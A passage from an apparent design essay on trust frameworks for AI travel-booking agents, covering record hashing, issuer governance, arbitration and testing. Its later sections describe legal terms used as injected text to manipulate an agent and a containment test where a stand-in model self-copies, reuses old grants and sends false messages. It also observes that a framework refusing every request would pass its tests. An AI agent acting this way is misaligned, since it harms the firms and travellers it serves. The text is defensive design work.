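Sharif's records contain hashes and identifiers instead of full messages, partly to protect privacy. But anyone who can guess a message can hash the guess and compare it with the record. If a request varies only by hotel, price and date, 500 hotels, 900 prices and 365 dates give about 164 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each request before hashing it and reveal that number only in a dispute.

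If B's gateway rewrites A's message for C, A's signature no longer matches the text. When a gateway adds its own signature, King and colleagues require it to preserve evidence of the original. They also require audit logs to record the agent, the principal, the chain of delegation, the resource, the decision and the policy behind it. A receipt with these details could show an arbitrator who approved what, but it couldn't settle a dispute about the result, such as whether a room was clean.

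### Who admits and expels issuers?

Every design needs someone to decide whose credentials to accept. On the web, browser makers decide. Few sites would buy certificates from an authority that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla don't accept, so certificate authorities submit to regular audits and publish reports on their mistakes.

Browser makers have used this power several times. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it soon went bankrupt. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust after Entrust repeatedly failed to follow the rules.

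A federation of travel firms would need similar power over its issuers, but it couldn't copy Chrome's procedure exactly. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates, which gave website owners time to find another supplier. If an agent's certificate lasts ten minutes, the same concession would give its owner at most ten minutes to switch. Members should therefore have a second issuer ready, and the federation should give notice before expelling an issuer unless there is an emergency.

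The federation also needs a way to detect a dishonest issuer. Audits alone may not be enough, since certificate authorities usually hire their own auditors. Public logs of website certificates provide another check, because website owners can search them for certificates they never ordered. Sharif recommends similar logs for agent passports, since malicious issuers are otherwise outside his framework's scope. But a public log of every short-lived certificate would show competitors how many agents A runs and when. It might be enough to log only the issuers' own certificates publicly and let each firm see the agent certificates logged under its own name.

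Any organisation that can expel issuers can abuse that power. If large booking platforms ran the federation, they could reject an issuer that served a new competitor. Written admission rules, published reasons and an independent appeal would limit such abuse, and no company should vote on a direct competitor's case. Sharif wants operators to be able to find out why a service distrusts their agent and contest the decision. Issuers should have the same right, because one expulsion can affect thousands of agents that did nothing wrong.

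A workable design also needs a source of funding. Sharif points out that encrypted websites became nearly universal only after browsers and cloud companies enforced encryption and certificate authorities began issuing free certificates. A flat annual fee of 2,000 euros would hardly matter to a hotel chain but could keep out a guesthouse with six rooms. A small fee on each completed booking would be fairer to the guesthouse, but it would give the federation a reason to favour members with many bookings. Free basic certificates, with larger members paying for audits, might partly avoid both problems.

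### The Legal Context Protocol

Expelling C from the federation wouldn't return A's money. The Legal Context Protocol (2026), which the American Arbitration Association promotes, is a protocol for agreeing on legal terms and is meant to provide a way to recover such losses.

This would be most useful to A and C, which have no contract with each other. If both accepted the same terms at booking, they would already know which arbitrator would hear a complaint and which rules would apply. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention, so an award could be easier to collect abroad than a court judgment.

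But the agreement binds A only if its agent had authority to accept it. An employee who allows an agent to spend 900 euros on a hotel hasn't necessarily allowed it to give up A's right to go to court. The grant should therefore list the legal terms the agent may accept. If B accepts terms for A, B's authority must cover that too.

Legal terms are also untrusted text, and a dishonest firm could use them to manipulate the agent that reads them. A safer design would have ordinary software compare the hash of C's terms with the hashes of terms that A's lawyers have approved. A could then accept approved terms automatically and send any others to a person. The traveller may not be a party to the agreement at all, and consumer law in many countries limits what an arbitration clause can do.

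Arbitration also has to be cheap relative to the amount in dispute. Few firms would spend 2,000 euros to recover 590. A federation could handle small claims for a fixed fee, deciding them only on the signed receipts, and keep full hearings for larger losses. It could pay small refunds from a common fund and then recover the money from the member at fault. The shared fund would give members a reason to care whom the federation admits.

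### Tests before relying on a framework

A framework should first work between programs whose developers have never spoken to each other. To test this, separate teams would write the software for A, B and C, using only the published specification. The teams would exchange valid, expired and altered grants, as well as awkward cases such as a price without city tax, and all three programs should reach the same decisions. This test would probably have exposed the two versions of Sharif's chain. King and colleagues recommend interoperability events and shared test data, and the IETF already expects at least two independent implementations before a specification becomes a full Internet Standard.

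To test revocation, A would cancel B's grant while C is working. The testers should measure the time until the last gateway refuses and the last forbidden action takes effect, not just until the notice arrives. They should repeat the test with one gateway disconnected and with B refusing to pass on any message. The results should include the slowest cases, since an average of five seconds could hide a gateway that never responds.

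A few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. If a test never fails in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. That limit is nearly 10 percent after 30 runs and about 1 percent after 300.

The containment test would replace B's model with a program the testers fully control. That program would try every tool it can reach, copy itself, reuse old grants and send false messages to C. Before the test, the designers would have to state the maximum damage, for example 600 euros and one traveller's contact details. The framework would fail if the program exceeded either limit. The framework should still pass if the program books the testers' own bad hotel for 590 euros, but the test report should list this as a loss the design permits, because a buyer might otherwise think that containment prevents bad purchases.

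In another test, B would refuse to cooperate, and an independent arbitrator would have only the records from A and C. The arbitrator should still be able to determine what A allowed, what B passed on and what C did. If this requires B's private log, a firm with something to hide can block the investigation by withholding it.

A framework that refused every request would pass most of these tests, so testers must also count the legitimate bookings that fail. They should ask a small guesthouse to join without help from the developers, and record how long it takes and what it costs. If joining takes three months and requires a security consultant, the guesthouse will probably keep taking bookings by email.
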